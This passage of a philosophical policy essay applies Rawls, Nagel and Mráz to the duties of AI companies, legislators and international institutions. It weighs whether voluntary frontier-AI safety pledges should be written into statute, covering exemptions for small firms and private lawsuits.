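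The condition about cost matters a good deal for companies. Holding back a model alone might ruin B, but supporting a law that also restrains its rivals would cost it much less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company that sincerely takes that position has a strong reason, under Rawls's duty, to press for a rule covering everyone. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the two companies' leaders did call for stricter rules on 30 November, citing their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases. But speeches cost a company very little, and it would do more by supporting a particular bill that would restrict its own products.

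Legislators can do more than any company because they can pass the law. If they know that a danger is serious and that a reasonable rule would reduce it, they cannot use the burden on companies as an excuse, because Rawls's condition concerns the burden on the people who have the duty.

### Does Nagel's view require wider authority?

Nagel accepts part of this, since he thinks people must create a state to secure peace and basic rights. His view therefore gives the residents' own government a reason, unrelated to equality, to regulate the companies if dangerous models threaten the residents' lives. But he writes, in a passage that Mráz quotes, that "we do not have an obligation to live in a just society with everyone".

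Nagel thinks governments must respect foreigners' basic rights, show some humanity when they bargain and avoid propping up unjust regimes, but Mráz argues that he cannot stop at these duties. Suppose one government stops its companies from buying minerals dug by forced labour. If another country's companies simply take over the contracts, the first country has lost money and the miners are no better off. Governments may then say that nobody can expect them to make a sacrifice that others will exploit, an excuse the philosopher Thomas Pogge calls the "sucker exemption". Mráz thinks only a coercive authority over all the governments can remove this excuse.

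In Mráz's view, the basic rights that Nagel accepts already give people a duty to create a wider authority. Once it existed, Nagel's own theory would make it answerable for arbitrary inequalities. People would then owe one another equal treatment under it, even though they had not created it for the sake of equality. Mráz claims only a prima facie duty, which other considerations could outweigh.

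He infers too quickly from the need for assurance that a ruler is needed. People usually still have a duty to stay out of wrongdoing even if someone else would take their place. A shopkeeper who refuses stolen goods acts rightly even if the thief sells them next door. A government can therefore stop buying the minerals without assurance that its rivals will stop too. It needs their cooperation only to protect the miners. Similarly, A must not endanger the residents even if D is about to, but only a rule that binds both can keep the residents safe from both.

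Cooperation does not always need a sovereign. Nagel allowed that people might need institutions "short of sovereignty" to fulfil their minimal duties to foreigners. An international inspectorate might give governments enough confidence in one another to restrain their AI companies, without ruling anyone or claiming to act in individuals' names. On Nagel's view, such a body would protect basic rights without creating duties of socioeconomic justice. Mráz has shown that Nagel should accept a duty to build some international institutions, but not that they must be the kind that would make equality a requirement of justice.

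Nagel also doubted that people could build just global institutions from the start, writing that "the path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice". He thought that states had usually begun as concentrations of unjust power, and that their subjects had then demanded justification from those in power. He expected global institutions to develop the same way, first serving the most powerful countries and only later facing demands for justice.

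Mráz answers that the path need not be so grim. Following Pogge, he suggests a gradual move towards a federal system that gives some powers to global bodies and returns others to local ones. The European Union offers some support for his view, since its members built common courts and laws by treaty rather than conquest. But they had functioning states to build on and American military protection for much of the time. Even if Nagel's prediction is right about most of the world, it would not permit anyone to design an unjust institution when a fairer one was available.

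### Should governments codify the pledges?

A domestic version of Nagel's worry is that the first rules for frontier AI will serve the companies that help to write them. The signatories of the White House accord acknowledged that their measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The newsletter AI Central argues that codifying the measures would favour the signatories, because they already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while smaller competitors and developers who publish their model weights would have to pay to set these up. It sees the big companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out rivals.

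Legislators can partly answer this objection by exempting smaller companies. California requires a published framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took a very large amount of computing to train. This exemption carries a risk, since a small company might one day build a very dangerous model cheaply. The suspicion about motives is also a weaker objection than it seems, because a company can profit from a rule that protects the public, as makers of safe cars do when a government bans unsafe ones. The better test is whether the rule is as strict as the danger warrants, and whether D could comply at a reasonable cost.

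A column in the L.A. Times argues, by contrast, that the regulation the big companies have proposed amounts to self-regulation. Both complaints could be right, because a rule could burden newcomers with paperwork while requiring little of the companies that wrote it. Legislators would be more likely to notice both faults if they let D, independent researchers and the residents comment on a draft.

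Speed is a stronger reason for keeping pledges voluntary. Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. Few legislatures could revise a statute so often. The Cato Institute calls the White House framework "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. But a procedure that lets a company improve its safeguards within weeks also lets it weaken them that quickly, and one of Anthropic's nine versions dropped its commitment to pause.

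Legislators can set a general duty in statute and leave the detailed tests to a regulator or a code of practice, as the European Union has done. How much a law hinders innovation depends on the same choices. A law that only makes companies follow their own frameworks is easy to obey, so it may prevent little harm. A ban on releasing certain models would protect people more if legislators chose the limit well, but a bad limit would deprive them of useful products.

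The main argument for a statute is that it binds companies that would never sign a pledge. If the law covers D, A no longer loses customers to D by obeying it, so the law changes the companies' commercial incentives, which the White House accord did not. Supporters of self-regulation can reply that D might move abroad. Even if it did, the government could still forbid D to sell a dangerous model to the country's residents, as the European Union does with companies based elsewhere.

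The laws passed so far only partly support another defense of statutes, that they give victims a hearing. In California and New York, a resident harmed by AI cannot sue for the fines in the frontier AI statutes and must rely on an attorney general to act. An official may have political reasons not to act, or may doubt the whole enterprise. AI Central reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors.

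Legislators could let injured people sue under the statutes themselves. The companies would object that juries might use hindsight to punish reasonable decisions, and that companies might hide test results for fear of lawsuits. A law could meet much of this objection by protecting companies that had honestly disclosed their tests and stayed below a publicly set limit. The residents would then have a legal claim against D as well as against A. B and C could no longer waive that claim for them.
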